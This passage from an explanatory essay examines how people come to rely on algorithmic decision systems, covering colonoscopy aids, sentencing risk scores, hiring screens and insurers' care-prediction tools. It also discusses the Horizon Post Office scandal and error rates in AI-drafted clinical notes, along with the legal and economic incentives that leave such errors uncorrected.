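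A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after use of a similar aid. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with the aid, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment, that final rate was no different from their starting rate.

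Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may therefore be temporary. But their trial does not rule out a loss among experienced doctors, since its margin of error would allow a fall from 28 to roughly 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish drop.

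Applying either result to ranking systems takes some guesswork. Researchers can measure a doctor's unaided skill because a laboratory can confirm whether a growth was an adenoma. They can't test a recruiter the same way, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Some recruiters may also have had little skill at prediction to lose. They could more clearly lose practice at reading an unusual CV and working out what the person has done.

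### Losing the old procedure

Users can depend on a system even if they keep the skills to work without it, because they may no longer have enough staff to do so. Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications in each hiring round and its recruiters need six minutes to read each one, or 100 hours in all. A screening system leaves them 200 to read, which takes 20 hours, and the company cuts the team to match. If the system then fails, the remaining recruiters have time to read only a fifth of the applications.

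This can happen even when the system works well. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, also reviewed by Sánchez, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. The trial did not cut staff, but a screening programme that cut its reading capacity by 44 per cent would later have to expand its remaining capacity by almost 80 per cent to go back to two readers.

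Users may also lose the information their old method relied on. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a selective American university that began showing admissions officers each applicant's predicted chance of admission. During the pandemic, many applicants had stopped submitting standardised test scores, and the number of applications had risen. If the university dropped its predictions, its officers could not simply return to the test scores, because many applicants would not have submitted any.

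There is less direct evidence for this form of dependence than for lost attention or skill. Experiments on users usually leave the old procedure in place, so they cannot show what happens once an organisation has dismantled it. The most informative evidence would come from having current staff run the old procedure for a week and counting the cases they complete.

### Following the score for protection

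A recruiter who suspects that the software has misread an applicant's CV can interview her anyway. If she gets the job and does badly, a manager may ask why the recruiter ignored the software's recommendation. If the recruiter follows the recommendation and rejects an applicant who would have done well, nobody will find out. Recruiters are therefore blamed mostly for overriding the software, even if their judgment is better.

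The EDPS says that staff may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right, but it gives no figures. Sánchez describes a similar problem for doctors, who may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation and for disregarding available information if they reject a correct one.

Some evidence on blame comes from Virginia, where courts began using risk scores, calculated with simple points formulas, in sentencing in the early 2000s. For sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range and a low score changed nothing, so the tool should have made sentences longer. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people convicted of rape with defendants whom the scores did not affect, before and after the change. Instead of rising, the probability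 of incarceration for rape fell by five percentage points, and sentences became about 24 per cent shorter.

Their preferred explanation is that a low score protected judges from blame. A judge may face a public outcry if someone they release reoffends, but rarely hears about it if they imprison someone harmless. A judge can cite a low score as a second opinion. Several judges suggested this explanation in interviews. It remains a hypothesis, since the scores may also have persuaded judges that these defendants were less dangerous than they had thought, although the scores only ranked defendants against one another and gave no probability of reoffending.

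If the explanation is right, protection from blame can make decisions more lenient as well as harsher, and a judge may come to depend on the score without believing it is accurate.

### Exposure, capacity and trust

Dependence need not grow steadily. Raji and Liu built a model in which a judge's response to a score changes from case to case. If the score's recommendation matches what the judge would have decided anyway, nothing changes. If it differs, the judge follows it with probability *J*. In the exposure version of the model,

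*J* for the next case = *b* + *a* × share of earlier cases that carried a score

where *b* is the judge's starting tendency to follow the score and *a* is the strength of the effect of exposure. With invented values of 0.2 for *b* and 0.6 for *a*, a judge who sees scores in half of all cases follows half of the recommendations that conflict with the judge's own view. A judge who sees them in every case follows 80 per cent. Suppose that obeying the score completely would add 10 cash bail orders per 100 cases. A trial that showed scores in half the cases would find 5 extra orders per 100 scored cases, but full use would produce 8.

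The other two versions lower *J*. The capacity version does so as the judge sees more high-risk scores, because a court can respond to only so many warnings, and the trust version does so when the judge sees the score proved wrong.

Raji and Liu based these assumptions on research in psychology and other fields and applied them to simulated judges, using the Dane County case data. Changing how they distributed the scores among the simulated judges changed the measured effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. The original researchers had tested whether the score in one case affected decisions in later cases and found no sign that it did. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffled the order of cases without changing the share that had a score, so it would have missed an effect of how often judges saw scores on average.

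The trust version applies only if users see outcomes, so some users might never become suspicious. In the earlier hiring example, recruiters could see only a third of the screen's mistakes, so the screen would appear to be wrong about 6 per cent of applicants when it was actually wrong about 18 per cent.

### Judges who used the score less

In Virginia, offenders' scores clearly affected sentencing at first, but reliance on them faded. Nonviolent offenders with low scores received a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just either side of the cut-off, who should be alike in most other respects. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer.

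The gap between the two groups was widest in the first two years of statewide use, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. Meanwhile, the share of low-scoring offenders who received an alternative sentence fell gradually from 45–50 per cent to 35–40 per cent by 2017. Judges may have paid most attention while the tool was new and training was frequent, or they may have tried it and found it unhelpful. The decline in alternative sentences could also have other causes, such as a shortage of treatment places.

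Part of the reason may be that judges wanted something different from what the formula measured. The formula added 13 points to the risk score for being under 30, but only 9 for having been imprisoned as an adult five or more times. Courts, however, have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Among defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare those under 23 from jail or prison than older ones. One Virginia judge did not use the scores and compared them to consulting psychics.

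*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports, from interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, that judges there also overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing tool, which they called "useless" and "a waste of time". It attributes this more to how the courts were organised than to personal distrust of algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude from a wider review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They note that most of these tools are classical statistical formulas, not machine learning.

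Professionals can resist an algorithmic tool in ways that records don't show. Lee and colleagues summarise fieldwork by Brayne and Christin, who found that professionals in a large urban police department and a mid-sized criminal court often resisted such tools. Where they did adopt them, they tended to move their discretion to less visible parts of the process. Something similar may have happened in Virginia, where officials told Stevenson and Doleac that courts were less likely to complete the required risk assessment when a plea deal already included an agreed sentence. A review of only the completed forms would miss those decisions.

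### Where reliance grows and where it fades

The university experiment helps explain the difference. Lee and colleagues built two equally accurate models that placed more than 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the admissions officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random. A more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed widely. This shows that the officers were not simply following the score. Because every application had a score, the experiment cannot show how having scores at all affected the officers.

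These officers still read the essays and recommendation letters, and no applicant passed or failed on the score alone. A sentencing judge also has to consider the whole case, whatever the score. In both settings, the score adds information to work the user does anyway. A hiring screen, by contrast, is useful because it removes work. The recruiter does not open the 800 rejected files, and checking them would use up the time the screen saved.

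Time pressure alone does not seem to make users depend on a system. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) says that large urban courts in the United States often have unmanageably large caseloads and that judges setting pretrial conditions lack both information and time. Yet risk scores have mostly had modest effects on pretrial decisions. Judges have unusual authority, and Stevenson and Doleac expect risk scores to be a weak way of changing their decisions unless departing from the scores carries a real penalty. A junior caseworker with a supervisor and a target to meet may face such a penalty every day.

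Reliance is therefore likely to grow where the system replaces users' own examination of the case, users do not see its errors, and they must justify departing from it. It is likely to fade where users examine each case anyway, have aims the score ignores, and can safely disregard it. This is an inference from very different professions, and no trial has varied these conditions separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives it some support, finding that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Much of the field evidence that reliance fades comes from judges. If the inference is correct, that evidence is a poor guide to how recruiters and benefits staff will behave.

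### Who would miss the system

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested that they had come to rely on the older model for work or company, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Whether or not their attachment was good for them, the users who complained had talked to the model themselves, so they knew it was gone and could say what they had lost.

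If the logistics company switched off its hiring screen, recruiters facing 1,000 unread applications would complain. Their loss would be real, but it would not show whether the screen had treated applicants fairly. Ines would not argue for or against the screen, because she does not know it exists and would not find out if the company kept it.

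## What organisations gain from leaving a system unchanged

Recruiters may defend a hiring screen because they can no longer manage without it. Their employer may also prefer to leave it unchanged because repairing it costs money now. Most of the harm from the screen's errors falls on applicants, who seldom learn of them and rarely complain.

### The deployer's inequality

A deployer that considers only its own costs will correct an error when

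*q* × *w* × *L* + *D* > *C*

Here *q* is the chance that someone challenges the error, *w* is the chance that the deployer loses the challenge, and *L* is the cost of losing. *D* is the direct loss that the error causes the deployer even if nobody complains, and *C* is the cost of the fix.

Suppose the logistics company learns that its software ignores earlier job titles. Over the rest of the contract, the defect will lead the company to reject ten people who would have done the job well. The company puts the chance of a legal claim at 2 per cent, the chance of losing it at 25 per cent and the cost of losing at £200,000, so it expects claims to cost £1,000. Filling the ten posts with slightly weaker candidates will cost it another £200 each. The vendor would charge £15,000 to repair and retest the software. With these invented figures, the company saves £12,000 by leaving the software unchanged.

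The ten applicants have more at stake. If each loses £5,000 in pay, they lose £50,000 between them. Some of that pay goes to the people hired instead, so society doesn't lose all of it. But even if society loses only half, that £25,000 is more than the repair would cost. The repair is therefore worth making, although the company has no financial reason to make it.

Few organisations make this calculation explicitly, and some correct errors because they think it right or because the law requires it. The costs may also fall on different people within one company. The head of recruitment pays for a repair out of this year's budget, whereas a lawsuit may take four years and its cost may come out of someone else's budget. Leaving the system unchanged can therefore look even better to the person deciding than to the company as a whole.

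### Who pays for the mistake

Suppose a lender finds a defect in its credit scoring that would also cost £15,000 to repair. If the defect makes ten risky borrowers look safe, and each defaults on £3,000, the lender loses £30,000. If it makes ten good borrowers look risky, the lender loses only the profit on their loans, which at £400 each is £4,000.

| Error | Expected cost of claims | Direct loss | Total | Does a £15,000 repair pay? |
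|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender accepts ten people who default | £0 | £30,000 | £30,000 | Yes |
| Lender refuses ten people who would repay | £1,000 | £4,000 | £5,000 | No |
| Employer rejects ten people who would do well | £1,000 | £2,000 | £3,000 | No |

The same staff and software are involved in both defects, but the lender will repair the first even if no customer complains and will leave the second.

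In practice the difference is probably larger, because the £4,000 never appears in the lender's accounts, and a lender that relied on those accounts would count it as zero. If the lender kept repairing only the defects that showed up in its accounts, it would end up with a system that was good at avoiding bad loans but still turned away many good customers.

### Whether competition removes bad systems

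A defender of these systems could reply that competition will correct them. An employer that underrates good applicants ends up with weaker staff than its rivals, who can hire the people it overlooked. Lenders that misjudge risk lose money and may fail. On this view, the people affected need no special protection, because organisations already have a financial reason to fix bad systems.

This argument is good for the first row of the table but much weaker for the other two, where the deployer's own loss is small. A logistics company will not go out of business because it lost £2,000 on ten slightly weaker supervisors, and it may never notice the loss.

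The argument also depends on rivals making different mistakes. A competitor that buys the same hiring software will reject the same ten people, so it won't benefit from hiring them. Something like this may be happening in American health insurance, where patients who change insurers to escape a tool may find that the new insurer uses it too. A company called naviHealth manages nursing home care for several insurers, using a tool that predicts how long patients will need to stay. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, found that Elevance, Cigna and the owner of Aetna had all bought similar capabilities. In a *Complaint* (2023) against Humana, patients make much the same allegations about naviHealth's tool as other patients make against UnitedHealth, the largest American insurer.

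Competition can even reward the error. People choose an insurance plan while they are fairly well, and few can judge how it will treat them in a nursing home years later. If one plan saves $100 a member by ending stays too soon and takes $50 off its premiums, it will look like the better buy and draw customers away from an insurer that pays for every necessary day.

### nH Predict and the 1 per cent target

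*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* concerns this prediction tool, nH Predict. UnitedHealth confirms in its court papers that it bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion. Relatives of two deceased patients sued in November 2023, and living patients had joined the case by April 2024. All the patients had Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that older Americans can choose instead of the public Medicare programme.

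An insurer receives premiums and federal funding for these members in advance, so it keeps whatever it does not spend on their care. If it stops paying for a nursing home before the patient is ready to leave, the patient must leave anyway or pay the bill. The insurer bears some of the cost of such mistakes, because a patient who goes home too early may return to hospital at its expense, but it pays nothing for a slow or painful recovery at home.

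Saving money is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing. UnitedHealth points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to reduce spending, and that regulators expect plans to limit unnecessary care. The dispute is over how far the tool determined which care counted as unnecessary.

In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that the company set targets to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the tool predicted. They say it disciplined and dismissed staff who missed these targets, regardless of what the patient needed. They also allege that it relied on few patients appealing.

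In February 2026, UnitedHealth described a different process in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients during their stays. They can approve more days, but only the medical directors, about 122 physicians, can deny coverage. If a coordinator is unsure that a stay is still necessary, the case goes to one of these directors. The company says the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to plan discharges and to help set review dates. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth denied the whole paragraph about the 1 per cent target, although it partly admitted some other paragraphs.

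The 1 per cent figure comes from STAT's reporting. On a stay of 17 days, 1 per cent is about four hours, so the target would make little sense for a single patient. In Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, the prize entry for the series, STAT calls it an "overall target", which suggests an average across many patients. If a coordinator had 50 patients whose predicted stays averaged 17 days, the predicted total would be 850 days, and the target would allow the actual total to be 8.5 days higher or lower. If four patients each stayed a week longer than predicted, the other 46 would have to leave a total of at least 19.5 days earlier than predicted to meet the target.

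Such a target would do little harm if the predictions were right on average, since short stays would balance long ones. But if the tool predicts 17 days for patients who need an average of 18.7, staff who meet the target will send people home about a day and a half too soon. Recorded stays will then be within 1 per cent of the predictions, which will make the tool look extremely accurate. This is another case of performative prediction, with staff performance reviews influencing the outcome as the interest rate did in the bank example.

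The two sides' accounts of the medical directors may be easier to reconcile than their accounts of the target. Even if physicians made every denial without looking at the tool, it could still influence when cases reached them. If coordinators faced pressure to end stays on the predicted date, they would refer more cases around that date, and more denials would follow. UnitedHealth's description of who signs the denial does not rule this out. There is also some evidence that physicians consulted the predictions. Ross and Herman found records of a naviHealth medical director citing the tool's estimate of 16.6 days to argue that a patient no longer qualified. She received her denial two days later. However, her insurer was Security Health Plan, so the case does not show what happened to UnitedHealth's members.

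### What the court has ordered so far

On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents discussing nH Predict and projected savings on nursing care, as well as the records of its internal AI Review Board (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The order also covers documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. These should show whether anyone's review or bonus depended on matching the tool's predictions. The judge wanted records from before the tool was introduced as well, partly because a Senate investigation had found that denials rose steeply afterwards.

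The judge refused the plaintiffs' request for nH Predict's source code, data and rules because they were not relevant to the remaining claims. An earlier ruling had dismissed most of the case on the ground that federal Medicare law overrides state law. The plaintiffs can still argue that UnitedHealth broke a promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A court can settle that without assessing whether the tool's estimates were accurate. Whichever side wins, the case could therefore end without anyone finding out which predictions were wrong, even if the tool is wrong about thousands of patients.

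The case could matter more for its effect on *L*. When a patient wins an ordinary appeal, the insurer pays roughly what it should have paid already. Suppose ending a stay early saves $5,000, one patient in ten appeals, 80 per cent of those appeals succeed, and each appeal costs the insurer $500 to handle. A wrongful denial then saves the insurer $5,000 at an expected cost of about $450. Even if every patient appealed and won, the insurer would be only $500 worse off than if it had paid at once. Appeals that only restore the payment are therefore a weak deterrent unless almost every patient appeals.

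A class action can demand more. The plaintiffs explain in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that they want damages based on how much they overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review. UnitedHealth responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the company had raised this defence a year too late, but the court allowed it on 1 September (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). If the defence succeeds, UnitedHealth could owe much less, regardless of how it used the tool.

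No court has decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue as a class, and set about 6 December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. The trial will therefore come at least four years after the families sued, and it may be later still because the September ruling moved an earlier deadline and required the parties to propose new dates.

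### Workday and its customers

UnitedHealth owns the company that built its tool. In hiring, the vendor and the deployer are usually separate organisations, so each can say the other is responsible.

Suppose 100 employers use the software that drops earlier job titles, and each expects to lose £3,000 from the defect. None of them would pay £15,000 alone for a repair, even though their combined loss of £300,000 is 20 times that cost. The vendor does not bear the loss and may hear no complaints. The employers could split the cost at £150 each, but somebody would have to discover the defect and organise the others, and most of the employers do not know it exists.

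*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the law can put more of the cost on the vendor. The lead plaintiff, Derek Mobley, says Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). He sued Workday rather than the employers. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent by taking over part of the screening they would traditionally have done.

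The potential liability is very large. Workday told the court that its customers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Some of those applications may not have been processed by any AI feature. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for applicants to pursue the age discrimination claim collectively. Workday had argued that its tools might work differently for each employer, but the judge held that the applicants shared an injury because they had been "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates".

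Workday is now trying to undo that decision and to stop the applicants from suing as a class over race, sex, age and disability. It filed both requests on 10 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, Workday argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court could only judge job by job whether Workday had acted as an employer's agent. It adds that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. She has not ruled on whether the software discriminated against anyone.

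Workday's argument has some force, because a vendor cannot control an employer that sets an absurd threshold, and it would be unfair to hold the vendor responsible for one. But this split in control also makes errors harder to trace. If a rejection depends on a feature from one company, settings chosen by another and a recruiter's habits, an applicant has to work out how each contributed to prove who was at fault. The employers also depend on a comparison they did not design and probably cannot inspect.

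The applicants also lack data on age. According to Workday, their expert did not analyse age because the records obtained from the company do not include it, and the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Leaving age out of a hiring system is a sensible precaution against discrimination, but it also makes age bias harder to detect, which lowers the vendor's chance of losing a lawsuit.

UnitedHealth and Workday both defend themselves in court by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. This may fully answer the plaintiffs' claims if that person really examines each case. But it helps the company even if the person usually follows the software, because the plaintiffs then have to prove what happened in thousands of separate decisions. A company may therefore have reason to keep a human reviewer even if the reviewer catches no errors.

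### A recommendation that a drug company paid for

Sometimes a third party pays for the recommendation. Practice Fusion, an American company, supplied doctors with patient-record software that also displayed alerts during appointments, using simple rules to suggest tests or treatments. In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. The company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer in return for using its software to influence prescriptions.

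Purdue Pharma, which makes the opioid OxyContin, had paid Practice Fusion nearly $1 million for an alert about managing pain. Purdue's marketing staff helped to design the alert, and Practice Fusion had promoted the arrangement as a way to sell more opioids. Purdue later pleaded guilty to charges that included these payments. The alerts recommended how doctors should treat patients rather than ranking them, and doctors had no obvious way to tell a paid alert from an impartial one.

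When a sponsor pays for how a system behaves, losing that payment adds to the cost of fixing the system. Practice Fusion, for example, could not make its alert impartial without giving up the sponsor's money. Greater accuracy would not have helped, because the alert was doing what the sponsor had paid for. Doctors who trusted the rest of the software had little reason to suspect the alert, and patients probably did not know it existed.

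Criminal fines and forfeiture made up about $26 million of the settlement. A penalty of that size should deter a company from taking a $1 million payment if it thinks its chance of getting caught is more than about 4 per cent. Nobody knows the real chance, because undiscovered arrangements leave no public record.

### Secrecy

A deployer can also reduce the expected cost of an error without fixing it by making the error harder to find or prove, and trade secrecy does both. The *Lokken* plaintiffs allege that when patients and doctors asked for their nH Predict reports, staff refused and called the information proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this too.

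Vendors have a legitimate interest in keeping source code and training data secret. A model that took years to develop would lose much of its value if a competitor could request a copy, and without some protection fewer companies might try to build a better one. This reasoning hardly applies to a patient's own predicted length of stay. Disclosing that prediction would not help a competitor rebuild the tool, but it would give the patient's doctor something specific to dispute.

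Secrecy can also keep deployers from learning what a system's errors cost them. An employer that cannot see how its vendor's software evaluates CVs has no good way to estimate that cost, so it may leave in place a defect it would gladly have paid to fix.

Courts can order confidential disclosure. This protects the vendor and lets the parties argue about the evidence, but other people affected by the same system learn very little. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's commentary on the March order, notes that the documents UnitedHealth discloses will not be public. If they show that the predictions were too short, patients at other insurers that use naviHealth may not find out until the trial, and may never find out if the case settles.

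### When correction pays

Deployers that lose money on bad predictions have a financial reason to improve them, which is why lenders put so much work into estimating default. But this incentive favours fixing errors that are common and expensive. If the job-title defect affects 50 of 10,000 applicants, removing it raises the software's accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and the vendor could probably gain more by working on something else.

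Legal liability can give deployers a reason to fix errors that cost them nothing directly. If the logistics company had to show rejected applicants what the software recorded about them, more applicants would discover errors, and the chance of a claim might rise from 2 to 40 per cent. The company's expected cost from claims would then rise from £1,000 to £20,000, which is more than the £15,000 cost of the repair. Disclosure would be enough to make the repair worthwhile, even if the law did not increase damages or make cases easier to win.

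Bad publicity may change how a company uses a system faster than the courts do. STAT began publishing its investigation of nH Predict in March 2023. UnitedHealth says that care coordinators have not used the tool since May 2023 when deciding whether to approve a nursing home stay in advance, but it does not say why they stopped. The reporting may have contributed, but federal regulators had also issued new rules for Medicare Advantage plans in April. UnitedHealth kept using the tool during stays, which is the use at the centre of the lawsuit. A company can also improve its reputation without repairing anything, for instance by changing a name. UnitedHealth renamed naviHealth as Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, though it may have had other reasons for doing so.

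Liability also gives companies a reason not to investigate their systems, because finding an error creates evidence that they knew about it. The March order requires UnitedHealth to hand over its AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and lawyers at other companies will have noticed. Suppose a report of an error would raise the logistics company's chance of losing a claim from 25 to 75 per cent. At the original 2 per cent chance of a claim, its expected cost would rise from £1,000 to £3,000. That is still far too little to justify a £15,000 repair, so the company would do better not to investigate. Courts could weaken this incentive by treating a failure to check as seriously as a failure to act on what a check found.

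## When the system writes the record

Courts, appeal officers and auditors check a decision by comparing it with a record of the facts. If software wrote the record and got a fact wrong, the decision can match the record and still be wrong. Ines at least had payslips and contracts to prove that the hiring screen had misread her career. Someone who only had a conversation may have no evidence to challenge the official note of it.

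### One sentence in a case note

In another invented case, Ruth, who is 81, asks her council for help with washing and dressing. A social worker visits her and records the conversation with an AI note-taking tool. Ruth mentions that her daughter used to come every morning but has since moved away. The tool's draft includes the sentence "Her daughter comes every morning." The social worker has four more notes to finish, so she corrects only the spelling of a medicine and pastes the draft into Ruth's file.

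The council ranks requests with a points formula. Each daily task a person cannot manage alone adds 4 points, daily help from family takes away 4, and the council arranges care for anyone with 6 or more. Ruth should have 8 points, but the false sentence on file leaves her with 4, and the council turns her down six weeks after the visit.

Ruth appeals, writing that nobody helps her in the mornings. The reviewing officer finds the opposite in the visit note, the assessment and a referral to a lunch club. All three come from the same sentence, but they look like three separate sources. Ruth's letter, written after the refusal, looks like a change of story. When the officer asks the social worker what she remembers, the social worker rereads her note before answering. The tool deleted the recording after 30 days. The officer recalculates the score, gets 4 again and rejects the appeal.

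The score is wrong if the true facts would have produced a different one. The officer has only the recorded facts, so they can check only whether the council calculated the score correctly from those facts, and it did. An auditor who recalculated 500 scores from 500 notes might find no mistakes. A phone call to Ruth's daughter would expose the error, but nothing in the file gives anyone a reason to ring her.

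### The Post Office and Horizon

The main precedent is Horizon, an accounting system without AI that Fujitsu built and the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches, and their contracts made them liable for missing money. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold, and if the till held less, the subpostmaster had to repay the difference.

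Some of the shortfalls existed only in Horizon. In one fault, found at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, the screen froze while the operator was entering an £8,000 cash delivery, and each further press of Enter recorded it again. Horizon recorded four deliveries, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. Subpostmasters could check Horizon independently by counting their cash, but when the two disagreed, the Post Office usually accepted Horizon's figure.

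Between 1999 and 2015, courts wrongly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. Other subpostmasters lost their contracts or covered the supposed losses with their own money. Campaigners and investigators have linked at least 13 suicides to the affair.

Seema Misra's accounts failed to balance from her first week at a branch in Surrey, while a trainer was still supervising her. She could not explain the shortfalls, so she borrowed money to cover them and signed off balances she knew were wrong. The faulty record had led her to create a second false record under her own name, and she later pleaded guilty to false accounting for it. Her expert witness struggled to get Horizon's data from the Post Office, whose lawyers learned of errors in the system shortly before her trial and did not tell her defence. In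 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing £74,609.84, and she went to prison while pregnant.

When the Post Office sued Lee Castleton over £25,859, he asked for records of other branches' complaints. Subpostmasters were making 12,000 to 15,000 calls a month about technical problems, but the Post Office's solicitor considered the request onerous and did not disclose the details. Castleton lost, and the legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see how many subpostmasters had unexplained shortfalls.

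### Who has to prove that a computer works

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required anyone relying on a computer-produced document in an English court to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), if a defendant shows that the software may have failed, the burden moves back to the party relying on it.

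A defendant usually needs the other side's data to get that far. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, asked ministers in March 2026 how people could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

It is less clear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze, 2022) blames it for the failure of earlier challenges to Horizon. But GoActuary's *On Trusting Technology*, an essay reposted on an actuaries' forum, says that as far as its author knows, nobody ever cited the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. A Fujitsu engineer also testified for the prosecution at Misra's trial, so the Post Office might well have met the old section 69 test with the same assurances. The failure to disclose known faults probably did more damage than the presumption, although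 the presumption made disclosure more important.

The faults came out through a group lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon "contained bugs, errors and defects". The Post Office settled for £58 million, but legal costs left the claimants with only about £12 million, or roughly £22,000 each. Appeal courts began quashing convictions in December 2020 and had overturned about 100 by February 2024. At that rate, clearing the other 800 would have taken 25 years. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 instead quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland together, and Scotland passed a similar law. The government accepted that this might clear some people who had stolen money.

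Neither the judgment nor the Act changed the presumption. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69, arguing that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some cases (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). In March she proposed a narrower rule, under which courts would still accept computer evidence unless someone reasonably challenged it, in which case they would need to be satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both amendments, the second after the minister offered to address the problem through court rules. In the March debate, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements and "their criminal processes have not ground to a halt".

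The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the court rules, approved a draft on 1 May for ministers to discuss with the peers. According to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. The concern is reasonable because many routine prosecutions, such as those for driving offences, rely on computer evidence. But the draft is modest. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes its purpose as encouraging compliance with conditions already in statute. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October. It did not change the part on hearsay, where the draft belongs, so the presumption that a computer worked appears still to stand.

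The Post Office has continued to defend older convictions. In March 2026 it was opposing the first appeal over Capture, the program some branches used before Horizon. In a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish told the Lords that the convicted person had already died.

The Ministry of Justice wants new rules to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and video. An AI-drafted police report fits both descriptions, since the software generates the text from a recording, which raises the question of whether the rules would cover it. PROBabLE Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that it should consider generative AI that produces witness statements and crime reports.

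### Notes from clinics and home visits

Many doctors now use tools much like the one in Ruth's case. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-drafted medical notes against transcripts. The transcripts did not support 1.47 per cent of the sentences, and the clinicians classed 44 per cent of those errors as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The drafts also left out relevant information from 3.45 per cent of the transcript sentences.

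These rates are per sentence, so the chance of an error somewhere in a note is higher. If errors are independent, a 25-sentence draft has a 31 per cent chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence (1 − 0.9853²⁵) and about a 15 per cent chance of containing a major one. The average includes experimental versions that did worse than the best one, and some of the researchers worked for a company that sells such a tool.

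Errors can also enter during transcription, before the summary is written. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found invented phrases or sentences in about 1 per cent of transcripts produced by Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. The rate was higher for people with aphasia, a language disorder, whose speech tends to include longer pauses. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but an average rate can still hide a higher one for people who speak slowly or unclearly, as many people seeking social care do.

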